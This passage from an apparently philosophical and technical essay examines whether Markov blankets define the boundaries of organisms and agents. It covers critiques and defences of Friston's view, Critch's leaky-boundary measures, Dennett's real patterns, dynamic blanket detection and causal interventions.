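One objection is that the network is too crude. The hammer stretches a tendon and a muscle, and the stretch sends a signal along a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, where it excites the motor neurons. If we add the nerve signal to the network, it replaces the hammer as the co-parent of the motor command, and the hammer is no longer part of the blanket.

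That repair raises the more serious problem. The blanket has moved from the doctor's hand to the inside of the patient's leg, although only the list of variables has changed. The list could change again, because the nerve signal acts through chemicals at a synapse, and those act through ions at a channel. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson: "There is always a cause even 'closer' to the brain". The line between a sensory state and the rest of the world depends on which cause is nearest, and a modeller can nearly always add a nearer one.

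How finely a researcher records the variables also matters. Suppose that hammer taps come in four equally likely strengths, that the nerve signal always matches the tap, and that the spinal response always matches the signal, ignoring the patient's own commands. For a researcher who records all four levels of the signal, the signal separates the response from the tap. A second researcher studying the same leg records only whether the signal was weak or strong, with two levels in each class. The recorded signal no longer separates them, because the response still provides one bit of information about the tap, namely which of two possible strengths it had.

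Data and purpose further limit the choice of model. Brain scans that average over many thousands of neurons can't support a model with a variable for each neuron. Researchers also usually compare models by weighing fit to the data against complexity, so they choose the simplest model that predicts well enough rather than the most complete one. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply detect the relevant blanket and infer the system's boundary from it.

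Several commentators add that the crucial choices are made before a blanket is identified. In *There is no "inference within a model"*, Facchin (2022) points out that the recipe for finding a system's blanket needs a starting variable, so one must already know which variables make up the system. Raja, Baggs and colleagues (2022), in *The emperor has no blanket!*, describe an animal judging whether it will fit through a gap between two obstacles. A modeller could describe the surroundings by the position of each obstacle, in which case the animal must infer how the gap relates to its body, or by the width of the gap relative to its body, in which case it detects that relation. Blankets can't be used to choose between these descriptions, since each has its own blankets. Rorot, Korbak and colleagues (2022) argue in *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics* that finding an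 exact Friston blanket takes the full equations of the system's behaviour, and that someone who has those equations has little left to learn from the blanket.

Even if this argument is right, conditional independence is still a matter of fact. Once the variables and their probabilities are given, {intention, spinal neurons, hammer} is a blanket of the motor command. The modeller's choices only determine which of many true statistical claims we look at. But we can't infer a real boundary from one of those claims unless somebody can say why one set of variables has priority.

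### Literalists, realists and instrumentalists

Bruineberg and colleagues offer three ways to understand the claim that an organism has a Markov blanket. The literalist holds that the world itself is a network of interacting systems, each made of smaller networks, so blankets are among its parts. The realist thinks that blankets represent real boundaries, as a line on a map can represent a coast. The instrumentalist says only that it is useful to model organisms this way.

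Literalism makes the boundary fully real, but only by assuming that reality has the structure of the mathematics. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, place this assumption in the tradition of Plato and Pythagoras. They think its defenders must explain how a mathematical object could have the causal powers it would need to do a membrane's work. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, is more relaxed about the assumption, noting that some people have seriously argued that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid like the Game of Life. That shows that one can hold literalism but gives no reason to hold it, and nobody can derive one from Pearl's definition.

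The realist has to justify choosing one model of the organism over the others. Some try to do this with the free energy principle itself, by counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy, but this criterion excludes too few systems. Bruineberg and colleagues cite work that treats the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, as a minimiser of free energy, and other work that applies the same framework to enzyme reactions and the Earth's climate. If the realist chooses the model on other grounds, such as what biologists know about membranes, the realist has already used those grounds to locate the boundary.

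Instrumentalism avoids these troubles, and Bruineberg and colleagues call it "less problematic but also less interesting". Treating a Markov blanket as a useful modelling tool doesn't establish where the mind ends. Menary and Gillett observe that Pearl blankets are equally compatible with Hohwy's view that the mind stops at the skull and with the view that it extends into the tools a person is using. Colombo objects that instrumentalism presupposes that the modelling tool is useful, and he doubts that models based on the free energy principle have yet made new predictions or guided successful interventions.

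Andrews (2022), in *Making reification concrete*, accepts that the mathematics establishes no philosophical conclusions by itself but thinks that the critics have misread the field. Andrews compares scientific modelling to a children's game of pretending that sand is lava, which is harmless as long as the players remember that it is sand. On this reading, saying "the cell has a Markov blanket" is part of the pretence, and a mistake occurs only if somebody forms a false belief about what causes what.

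This reading is generous, and Friston's own commentary makes it hard to apply in every case. Asked whether the free energy principle uses blankets "in an ontological sense", he answers yes. He says they model the actual boundaries of living systems, though one may be a realist or an instrumentalist about the model. Ramstead insists that the principle is physics and not metaphysics. Because the theory's main defenders disagree this much, a reader can't assume that a claim about blankets is only a claim about the model.

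### What the defenders answer

Beck (2022), in *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*, rejects the contrast between map and territory on the grounds that all anyone has is models and data for comparing them. For Beck, a blanket found in the observations themselves marks out an object, because an observer who watches the boundary can predict what happens outside and ignore what is inside. That is why it seldom matters that a proton has parts. This definition of an object is clear and usable, but so easy to satisfy that persons 5 and 6 in the row passing on a rumour would together count as an object. Even if all knowledge comes through models, some divisions reflect a feature of the world and others don't, and Beck's test doesn't distinguish between them.

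A better reply, to my mind the best in the collection if one may judge by how directly it meets the argument, comes from

Kiefer and Hohwy (2022) point out in *Bayesian realism and structural representation* that contour lines on a map do represent something, namely the height of the ground. They are more abstract than the blue line of a river, but a walker who trusts them will find the slope where the map shows it. A network can likewise share its structure with the world. The availability of many networks shows only that the world contains many patterns of dependence, some more interesting than others, and a realist can accept them all.

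Their point about contour lines is right, but it establishes little. The 100-metre contour joins places that really are 100 metres high, but the hill has no edge there, and a cartographer who worked in feet would have drawn the lines elsewhere. In Smith and Varzi's terms, the contour is a fiat boundary that rests on real facts. A Markov blanket can be real in that sense without marking where an organism ends. Kiefer and Hohwy come close to agreeing. They write that people can tell organisms from their environments "well enough without" the free energy principle, which is interesting because it explains how systems maintain their boundaries, "however initially identified".

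Perhaps it was a mistake to expect a single boundary. A general theory of agents could allow an agent to have several boundaries, all of them real, and use further assumptions to pick one for a given purpose. Friston takes this view of blankets, holding that none is privileged but that this doesn't make them arbitrary. The philosopher Andy Clark had already said something similar in *How to knit your own Markov blanket* (2017), which Bruineberg and colleagues quote with some approval. Clark takes the discovery of a blanket as a sign of "some kind of boundary responsible for those statistical independencies", and adds that such boundaries are often "malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)".

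Clark's version is stronger than a bare appeal to plurality because the word "responsible" requires something in the world that produces the independence, as a cell's membrane might. This excludes persons 5 and 6, or at least gives them no special standing, because all that produces their blanket is that everybody in the row listens to one neighbour, which is equally true everywhere else in the row. But to find out what is responsible, we have to investigate the mechanism, and the blanket is at most a clue about where to look.

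It can also be hard to tell whether a boundary has shifted or only the researcher's interest has. In *Free-energy pragmatics*, Hipólito and van Es (2022) give the example of a baseball outfielder. A researcher needs to consider the player, the ball and the field to explain a catch, but also the other players and the score to explain the player's part in the game. Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein have argued that the boundary of the mind really does move as the organism's activity changes. Hipólito and van Es reply that the researcher's question determines which processes count as part of the activity, and they don't take the argument further.

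In *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022) accuse the critics of assuming that a blanket can represent a real boundary only if the organism literally possesses one. They argue that scientific models are nearly always idealised, and that an idealised model can still be approximately true. This is a fair defence of realism in general, but Bruineberg and colleagues had already separated the realist from the literalist, and their objection to the realist concerned the choice of model. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff answer that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the scientist wants to explain autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself, including its boundary.

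Raja and colleagues object from the other side that Bruineberg and colleagues were too polite. The article ends by granting Friston blankets a project of their own. Raja and colleagues would have preferred it to say flatly that such blankets can't find the boundaries of living or thinking things, as the child in Andersen's story says that the emperor has no clothes. Bruineberg and colleagues titled their response to the commentaries *The Emperor Is Naked*.

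### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff's answer relies on the premise that an organism's boundary is real because the organism produces and maintains it. This premise is not part of the definition of a Markov blanket. It comes from enactivism, a school that traces the mind to the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff think blankets can express the premise, but enactivists disagree. Raja and colleagues, who also credit Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer with the point, object that a blanket can model what passes through a cell's membrane but not how the cell makes the membrane. A model that starts with the blanket in place assumes the boundary that needs explaining.

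Nave (2022) takes this further in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, arguing that cells are much more like candle flames than Friston allowed when he contrasted the two. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, the whole outer membrane turns over in roughly four to ten minutes, and the enzymes inside a cell are also much shorter-lived than the cell. A blanket made of particular molecules would therefore be gone long before the organism died.

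A realist could say that the blanket consists of lasting roles, such as "membrane", that different molecules fill in turn. Nave replies that one must then identify the organisation that persists through this replacement before looking for any independence in it, and that it is unclear what the blanket adds after that. An instrumentalist may treat the membrane as fixed to study, for example, how a body regulates its temperature, but in a theory of life that simplification leaves out what distinguishes an organism from a machine. The beam connecting two coupled pendulums is still there after they run down, so they can be pushed again, whereas a cell that stops working loses the parts that made it a cell.

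Unlike conditional independence, self-production excludes the doctor's hammer, as well as persons 5 and 6, who do nothing to keep persons 4 and 7 in place. But a tennis ball has a real surface that it did not make, so self-production can't be what makes boundaries real in general. At most it identifies the boundaries of living things, or of agents if agents must be like living things in this respect. It also doesn't always give one answer. A spider spins and repairs its web and depends on it to live, so it is unclear whether the web is inside the spider's boundary. Still, this is a question about how spiders live, which biologists can study, and the answer doesn't depend on which variables a modeller included.

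A trained AI model does badly by this standard. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Other people and programs start the process that runs it, supply the electricity and replace the machines that fail. If they switch it off, the weights sit undamaged on a disk, like the beam between the pendulums, and the model works again when somebody reloads them. Animals also depend on outside supplies, but an animal turns its food into new membranes and enzymes, while a model turns electricity into text. An agent that repaired the software around it would do a little of what a cell does, though it still wouldn't make its own chips. The engineer's chatbot may still be an agent, because an agent may not have to be like an organism. But self-production can't make her text channel the chatbot's own boundary, because she built the channel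 and her company keeps it open.

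## The view that a boundary is an approximate barrier to information

No real membrane is completely sealed. Heat and radiation reach the inside of a cell without passing through any receptor, and under Pearl's definition a single such influence means the membrane is not a Markov blanket. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition of a boundary that allows for leaks and measures their size. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He intended the definition for AI safety problems, such as confining a system to fixed output channels, and hoped AI systems could learn to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole.

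### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. Each state $W_t$ describes the whole world at time t in full detail. He then splits it into four parts that between them cover everything exactly once:

$$W_t \leftrightarrow (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t).$$

V is the viscera, the inside of the system. A is the active boundary, the boundary features that the viscera mainly control, and P is the passive boundary, the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. E is the environment. These are Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states under other names, though Critch found Friston's writing hard to follow and built the definition from scratch.

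If the boundary is perfect, four direct influences are missing between one step and the next. The environment doesn't affect the next viscera or the next active boundary, and the viscera don't affect the next passive boundary or the next environment. To measure how far a system falls short of this, Critch uses conditional mutual information, the number of bits one variable tells you about another once a third is known. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent. Given a probability distribution φ over histories of the world, he defines

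$$\text{Infil}(\varphi) = \text{Agg}_t\; I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\varphi) = \text{Agg}_t\; I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

Agg is any way of combining the steps into one number, such as the average or the maximum.

Infiltration is the information that the environment's present state gives about the next viscera and active boundary, beyond what the present viscera and boundary already give. A flash of light that reaches a person's brain through the eyes adds nothing to infiltration, because the eyes belong to the passive boundary. An X-ray that damages a cell deep in the body without registering on any sense does add to it. Exfiltration is the same kind of leak in the other direction, from the viscera to the environment. An example is a brain scan that reveals a person's thoughts without the person having said or done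 anything.

When a boundary has little of either, Critch calls it an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because A carries influence outward and P carries it inward. It also covers a single time step, unlike independence at one moment or over whole histories.

Part of this idea appeared earlier in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), which treats individuality as a matter of degree. It measures new information flowing in from the environment with $I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$, where S is the whole system and E is the environment. If S includes the sense organs, that quantity counts everything the system perceives. Critch's formula leaves out the passive boundary at the next time step, so it doesn't count an animal's keen eyesight as a leak in its boundary.

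Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on related models of agents, welcomed the direction of the arrows but doubted that every boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part. Some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, to assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. This method always gives an answer, but the answer may mean very little when the two sides have nearly equal control.

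### A rule that keeps the division going

A whirl of smoke might have low infiltration for a second and then vanish. Critch therefore adds a fourth condition for living systems, that the viscera and boundary together implement a decision-making process that perpetuates the division.

Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present viscera and boundary and returns probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. The rule does not take the environment as an input, but the true probabilities may depend on it, so any such rule will usually be somewhat wrong. Critch suggests several measures of this error, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who uses the rule to predict the system. With that measure, the smallest error any decision rule can achieve at a given step is exactly the infiltration at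 that step. Infiltration therefore also measures, in bits, how much worse predictions of the system become when they ignore its environment beyond what it senses.

A decision rule can describe a system well over a long period only if the boundary stays fairly intact for that long, so the choices it describes must not lead to the boundary's destruction. If a cell swims into acid, for example, its old decision rule soon stops describing it. Critch admits that the condition is somewhat circular, because the system survives as a decision-maker by preserving the sense in which it is one. He adds a matching "situation rule" for the environment, which predicts the next state of the environment and passive boundary without using the viscera. If that rule also keeps working, the environment is hospitable enough to serve as the system's niche.

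Friston describes organisms as minimising surprise, whereas Critch thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers. The condition also resembles the enactivists' self-production, but it is weaker, since a system may preserve its boundary without having made it. It may be too weak, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule, including "stay as you are", and a stone on a quiet hillside remains a stone by following that rule.

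Critch expects different observers to agree on these boundaries because the definition depends only on mutual information and causation, not on anyone's tastes. He conjectures that colonies of living things tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries for the same reason, since strangers can converge on a rule they can all check. He calls this speculation but suspects that someone could prove a theorem along these lines.

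Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but he doesn't count this as a violation because each cell opened its membrane by following its own decision rule. Infiltration measures the crossing, but whether the crossing does harm depends on how it came about.

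### How small a leak has to be

Suppose the environment contains a bit that takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, afresh at every step, and that nothing on the boundary records it. In one step out of ten, at random, a bit inside the system copies it. In the other nine, the inside bit takes a fresh random value. The inside bit then matches the environment's previous bit with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, where chance alone would give 0.5. Infiltration is

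$$1 - H(0.55) = 1 - 0.9928 \approx 0.007 \text{ bits per step},$$

where H(0.55) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" 55% of the time.

That small figure depends on what else the viscera contain. If they also contain a marker that shows whether the latest bit was a copy, an observer can identify the one step in ten that fully reveals the environment's bit. Infiltration is then 0.1 bits per step, about fourteen times as much, although the copying is no more frequent.

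How leaky a boundary seems also depends on how the steps are combined. Suppose a second system is perfectly sealed except for one step in a thousand, at a known time, when it copies the environment's bit exactly. Its average infiltration is 0.001 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. The first system, without the marker, leaks 0.007 bits at every step, so it has the worse boundary by the average but the better one by the maximum. Critch allows either choice and sets no threshold for how much leakage is too much.

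Average infiltration can be low even when the information that gets through matters a great deal. Suppose someone outside chooses the environment's bit by a fair coin toss and holds it fixed for 1,000 steps, while the first system tallies its inside bits. The tally will contain about 550 bits of one kind and 450 of the other, and the majority reveals the outsider's choice with about 99.9% reliability. Yet the choice carries only one bit of information, so average infiltration over the run can't exceed 0.001 bits per step. If that bit is an instruction to shut down or to attack, the barrier is not a good one. A threshold therefore has to reflect what the information could do as well as how much of it gets through.

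A further problem is that infiltration depends on the distribution φ. If the environment's bit is 0 at every step of every history that φ allows, infiltration is zero because the bit never varies, even though the copying mechanism would still pass on a 1. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) makes the same criticism of the earlier measure of individuality, which depends on the states that researchers happen to observe. The paper argues that an organism's flexible response to its environment is a feature of the mechanisms that connect them, so it uses "effective information", which researchers calculate from those mechanisms. Other researchers go further and look for agents by intervening on the variables.

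Two observers will therefore agree on a system's infiltration if they agree on how to split the world and on which histories are likely. Critch's hope of agreement is reasonable for a cell in a dish, because biologists largely agree on both. It is less reasonable for a system in unfamiliar conditions, where observers may disagree about which histories are likely.

### Can a matter of degree be real?

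The philosopher Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a reason to think that approximate boundaries may be more than a convenience, even without a natural threshold. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using a process that produces five black squares separated by white ones. He then added random noise, from a little in some frames to a great deal in others. The squares are obvious in some frames, but in one the noise has obliterated them.

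Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. For most of the frames, describing the squares and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows, until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The squares can therefore be real in a frame where many dots are out of place.

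A leaky boundary can be real in the same way. We can describe what a cell does using only its inside and its membrane, then list the occasions when something got through unsensed. If the description and list together are shorter than an account that follows every molecule separately, the boundary is a real pattern by Dennett's test, despite the exceptions.

The test also excludes some groups that have exact blankets. In the row of people passing on a rumour, persons 4 and 7 perfectly screen off persons 5 and 6 from the rest of the row. But one rule, that everybody repeats what the previous person said, describes the whole row, so marking out 5 and 6 as a unit only makes the description longer. Treating a tennis ball as a unit makes the description shorter, because one path through the air replaces a separate path for each of its particles.

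The test doesn't identify a single best boundary. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that either is wrong about the data. How much error to accept depends on how serious mistakes are and how much effort one can spend on avoiding them. The engineer who draws her agent's boundary at the text channel and the colleague who includes the database could differ in the same way.

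McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any pattern is unreal. He points out that any set of data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Measurements of sea height show a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. The same measurements show hills and valleys of up to about 150 metres, which come from uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, whose causes include tides, currents and water density. Each pattern has causes in the world, and the others are noise relative to it. McAllister finds no criterion, including Dennett's, that separates real patterns from spurious ones, and he concludes that if any are real, all are.

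If he is right, calling a boundary a real pattern does little to recommend it. But some descriptions can still save more than others, even if no amount of saving separates real patterns from unreal ones. The tennis ball saves an enormous amount, while the pair in the row saves nothing. An account of approximate boundaries needs this kind of ranking more than a dividing line, although the ranking will still depend on the data and the language of description.

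### An agent that moves

Dennett's other main example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Individual cells stay in place and switch on or off. The glider exists only as a pattern, and it soon leaves behind all the cells that once composed it.

A modeller can draw a Markov blanket around a moving object if its path is known in advance. For a glider crossing an empty grid, a modeller with one node for each cell at each time can circle the nodes for the cells the glider will occupy. But almost anything we would call an agent changes course in response to what it perceives, so its path is not known in advance. In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published an objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, that no fixed set of nodes can then contain all of the agent and nothing else.

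Suppose an agent starts at place 0 in a row of numbered places. At each step a light shines red or green at random, and the agent steps left on red and right on green. The model has one node for each place at each time. After the first step the agent is at −1 or 1. If the modeller includes only the node for −1, the set misses the agent half the time. If the modeller includes both nodes, one of them is always empty. After ten steps the agent could be at any of eleven places, so a set that is sure to include it also includes ten empty places. Each of these sets has a Markov blanket, as every set does, but none of the blankets is sure to enclose only the agent.

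A Markov blanket depends on the probabilities of the variables before anyone learns their values, so waiting to see which way the agent goes does not settle whether a set of variables is a blanket. Once every value is known, there is nothing left to learn, and any set counts as a blanket.

The modeller could instead use a node that represents the agent at each moment, wherever it is. Demski answered that such a model already contains the agent as a unit. Someone must have worked out what belongs to the agent before drawing the graph, so the blanket can't be what identifies it. A model with one node for each of the agent's neurons has the same problem.

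John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this uses too narrow a notion of a blanket. Demski had been looking for a set of nodes that cuts a graph in two. In Wentworth's view, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one collection of variables independent of another, including a variable computed from many nodes. One example is "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin", which remains a single variable even though it refers to a different region of space when the grasshopper jumps.

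The reply works for the agent in the row. Let P be the colour of the light that the agent sees, A the step it has decided on, V whatever else it remembers, and E its place together with the rest of the world. The agent's next decision depends only on P, so infiltration is zero. Its next place depends only on E and A, and its memory has no effect on the lights, so exfiltration is zero too. The same four variables therefore give a perfect boundary wherever the agent goes. Critch's definition already permits this, because each of his four parts can be any feature of the whole world's state and need not be a region of space.

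But to compute "the colour that the agent sees" from a list of what is at every place, one first has to find the agent in the list. Wentworth accepts a similar point, that the simplest set-up lacks a piece related to the agent's location, though he still thinks agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets. It is also unclear what values V, A and P should take when the agent dies or divides in two.

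Demski later withdrew the objection as a general claim about blankets. He now thinks it rested on the unnecessary assumption that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal graph. He also defended the broader notion against Wentworth's concession, arguing that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Demski still found it hard to see how to recover inputs and outputs for a variable computed from scattered parts of the world. Critch can speak of perceptions coming in and actions going out because the arrows in a causal graph show which way influence runs, but a computed variable has no arrows of its own. In the example of the row of places, the rules gave the direction of influence. Independence alone would not give it for an agent known only through statistics.

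Biehl had already met the moving-agent problem in the thesis that criticised Friston's particle simulation, and had concluded that sets of random variables are unsuitable as a general definition of entities. The thesis instead proposes patterns that extend over time and consist of particular values of particular variables. For example, "at 0, then at −1" and "at 0, then at 1" are two different patterns, and neither includes an empty place.

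A pattern is already complete and has no alternatives left, so it is hard to say what it means for a pattern to act. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, solve this by comparing the pattern with other patterns. An entity acts at time t if another entity could have occupied the same variables at t, in the same surroundings, and yet differed at the next moment. In that case, no one could predict from the surroundings which would happen. Biehl and Polani call this an "extent action" if the two entities go on to occupy different variables, and a "value action" if they occupy the same variables with different values.

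The agent in the row performs an extent action only if it has already stored the colour and the light has gone out. While the red or green light is still shining, the surroundings differ between the two cases, and that difference explains the step. Biehl and Polani report that probabilities and measures of information are easy to write down for value actions, but that nobody had yet done this for extent actions. They also leave open which patterns count as entities, which requires a separate criterion.

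### Detecting a blanket whose members change

A more practical response is to use an algorithm to work out which parts of a system belong to the boundary at each moment. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead present one in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. At each time, it labels every observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, as environment, boundary or object. The labels can change, but an element can't pass from environment to object without being part of the boundary in between.

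Behind the labels is a small set of hidden variables, some for the environment (s), some for the boundary (b) and some for the object's inside (z). For a single object, they evolve from one step to the next by a matrix of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros prevent the environment and the inside from affecting each other directly. Each element's label determines which of the three groups of hidden variables drives what an observer sees of it. The algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden variables from the current labels and the labels from the hidden variables, and then updates the matrix and the other parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the highest score, which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity.

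Beck and Ramstead need the penalty because Markov blankets are so common, and allowing blankets to move adds vastly more. They therefore look for the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. This is close to Dennett's test, and their conclusions are about as modest as his. They say that good labels help with prediction and compression, but don't claim that the labelled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance".

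Their first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, the toy with five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end sends a ball flying from the other. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket always chose an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly still ones as the environment. Balls joined the boundary only during a collision, so the boundary was empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, either as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls, but they assign different balls to the boundary.

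Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on a flame burning along a fuse. Friston had once said that a flame could not have a blanket. They simulated 200 flames, recording temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along the fuse. In the best-scoring solution, the flame was labelled as the object and its leading and trailing edges as the boundary. When one flame went out, the object label disappeared. Other runs gave odder results, such as labelling the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but they scored lower. In the best solution, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, much as the agent's position did in the row of lights.

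The third test had only one thing to label, a point moving chaotically around the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor. The algorithm labelled it "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" as it crossed between them. Beck and Ramstead sensibly interpret this as a change of phase, but it shows that the algorithm can label a period of behaviour "object" when nothing is enclosed.

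Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gave a similar result on a simulation of particles that gather into a cell-like shape with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a later and more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the nucleus from the membrane without anyone labelling them first. But it also counted the membrane before and after a change of shape as two objects, whereas a biologist would probably see one membrane growing older. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

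These tests counter the objection that blankets can't follow a moving thing, at least in simulations where the modeller has already chosen what to measure. The algorithm can't yet make reliable forecasts. It assumes that the hidden variables evolve linearly and treats any departure from this as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon approach pure guesswork. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge both limits and plan to replace the linear model.

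Beck has since remarked that Markov blankets alone don't define objects. A blanket specifies where a boundary could be, and the statistics of what happens there over time make something an object of a given type. On this account, two objects with very different insides are of the same type if their boundaries behave identically in the same environment. This is a usable definition of a type, but it leaves the choice among possible boundaries to the preference for simplicity.

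*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm for product designers, who want a surface that does a job and may not care whether it is the most natural one in the data. It subtracts a penalty from a candidate boundary's score whenever the boundary misses a target that the designer has set. This version finds the same blanket as the original when the data are strong and the requirements are weak. The requirements dominate when the data are weak, and in the limit where the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine what kind of boundary the algorithm finds.

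## The view that only interventions can show where a boundary lies

Some researchers think that only interventions can locate a boundary, because a boundary depends on what acts on what, and records of an undisturbed system are usually not enough to determine that. For example, Critch's measure of infiltration is zero when a bit in the environment never varies, even if the system would copy a different value. Changing the bit and checking whether the inside changes tests whether the boundary is sealed.

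### Three graphs with the same independences

Let A be a variable inside a system, B its interface and C a variable outside, each with the value 0 or 1. In the records, A is 1 half the time, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time, whatever A is. Given B, C provides no further information about A, so B is a Markov blanket between inside and outside.

Several mechanisms could have produced these records. A might be a coin toss that B copies with 10% errors, and C might copy B in the same way (A → B → C). C might instead be the coin toss, with B copying C and A copying B (A ← B ← C). Or B might be the coin toss, with A and C both copying it (A ← B → C). The combination 1, 1, 1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.405, under all three mechanisms, and each of the other seven combinations also has the same probability under all three. Changing the numbers wouldn't distinguish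 the mechanisms, because every distribution that factorises on one of these graphs also factorises on the other two.

In Friston's terms, B is an active state in the first graph and a sensory state in the second. One can tell from the records that B is a blanket, but not whether it is active or sensory.

Brulé (2017), in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, calls such graphs "observationally equivalent" and notes that telling them apart takes either an intervention or additional causal knowledge. We often have that knowledge about familiar things, but we don't have it about a system we have only just encountered. For example, we know that the season affects whether people run their sprinklers, and that turning on a sprinkler doesn't change the season.

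Observational data sometimes reveal the direction of an influence. If A and C both acted on B, they would be independent until B was known, like motion and electricity in the alarm network. None of the three graphs above produces this pattern, so data that show it rule out all three.

### What setting a variable adds

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism alone. Suppose a technician sets off the householder's alarm with a test button. The factor p(a | e, m) drops out of the joint probability, because motion and electricity no longer determine the alarm, and the other seven variables have the distribution

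$$p(c)\,p(b)\,p(e)\,p(t)\,p(m \mid c, b)\,p(g \mid a = \text{on})\,p(j \mid a = \text{on}, t).$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, a householder who hears the alarm should raise the probability of motion from 10% to about 53%, but a technician who sets off the alarm herself should leave that probability at 10%. Gloria is more likely to call in both cases.

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the arrows only have to encode a correct factorisation. In a causal Bayesian network, an arrow from A to B means that A is "one of the things that determines" B, in the words of course notes from the University of Toronto. Each factor then describes a mechanism that keeps working when somebody overrides another. A causal network therefore gives a distribution for each possible intervention as well as one for the undisturbed system.

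This is enough to separate the three graphs. An observer who sees that B is 1 should put the chance that A is 1 at 90%, and the same for C, whichever graph is right. Setting B to 1 has different results:

| Graph | Chance that A is 1 after do(B = 1) | Chance that C is 1 after do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 50% | 90% |
| A ← B ← C | 90% | 50% |
| A ← B → C | 90% | 90% |

Interventions can also tell perfect copies apart, which tests of conditional independence cannot do. Suppose the engineer's chatbot keeps each incoming message in the server's memory and in a log file. If she edits the copy in memory before the program replies, the reply changes, but editing the log has no effect on it.

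The word "only" in this view is too strong, though. Brulé gives a standard formula for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

where z stands for the values of X's parents. It requires a researcher who already knows the arrows, has recorded the parents, and has seen each value of X alongside each z.

Even a correct causal graph may not be enough to predict the effect of intervening on a variable if there is no record of that variable's parents. In an example of Brulé's, X copies a hidden coin toss Z. In one version, Y is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 otherwise. In the other, Y is always 0. X and Z never differ unless someone intervenes, so Y stays at 0 in both versions and the records are identical. But if someone sets X to 1, Y becomes 1 half the time in the first version and stays at 0 in the second.

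### Thermostats and other controllers

That example looks contrived because X's influence on Y is invisible only as long as X matches Z exactly. A good thermostat produces the same kind of cancellation, in an example that people often credit to the economist Milton Friedman. Suppose the indoor temperature Y is the outdoor temperature X, plus the H degrees that the heater adds, plus some noise N from doors and windows. The thermostat aims for 20 degrees and offsets the weather exactly:

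$$Y = X + H + N, \qquad H = 20 - X.$$

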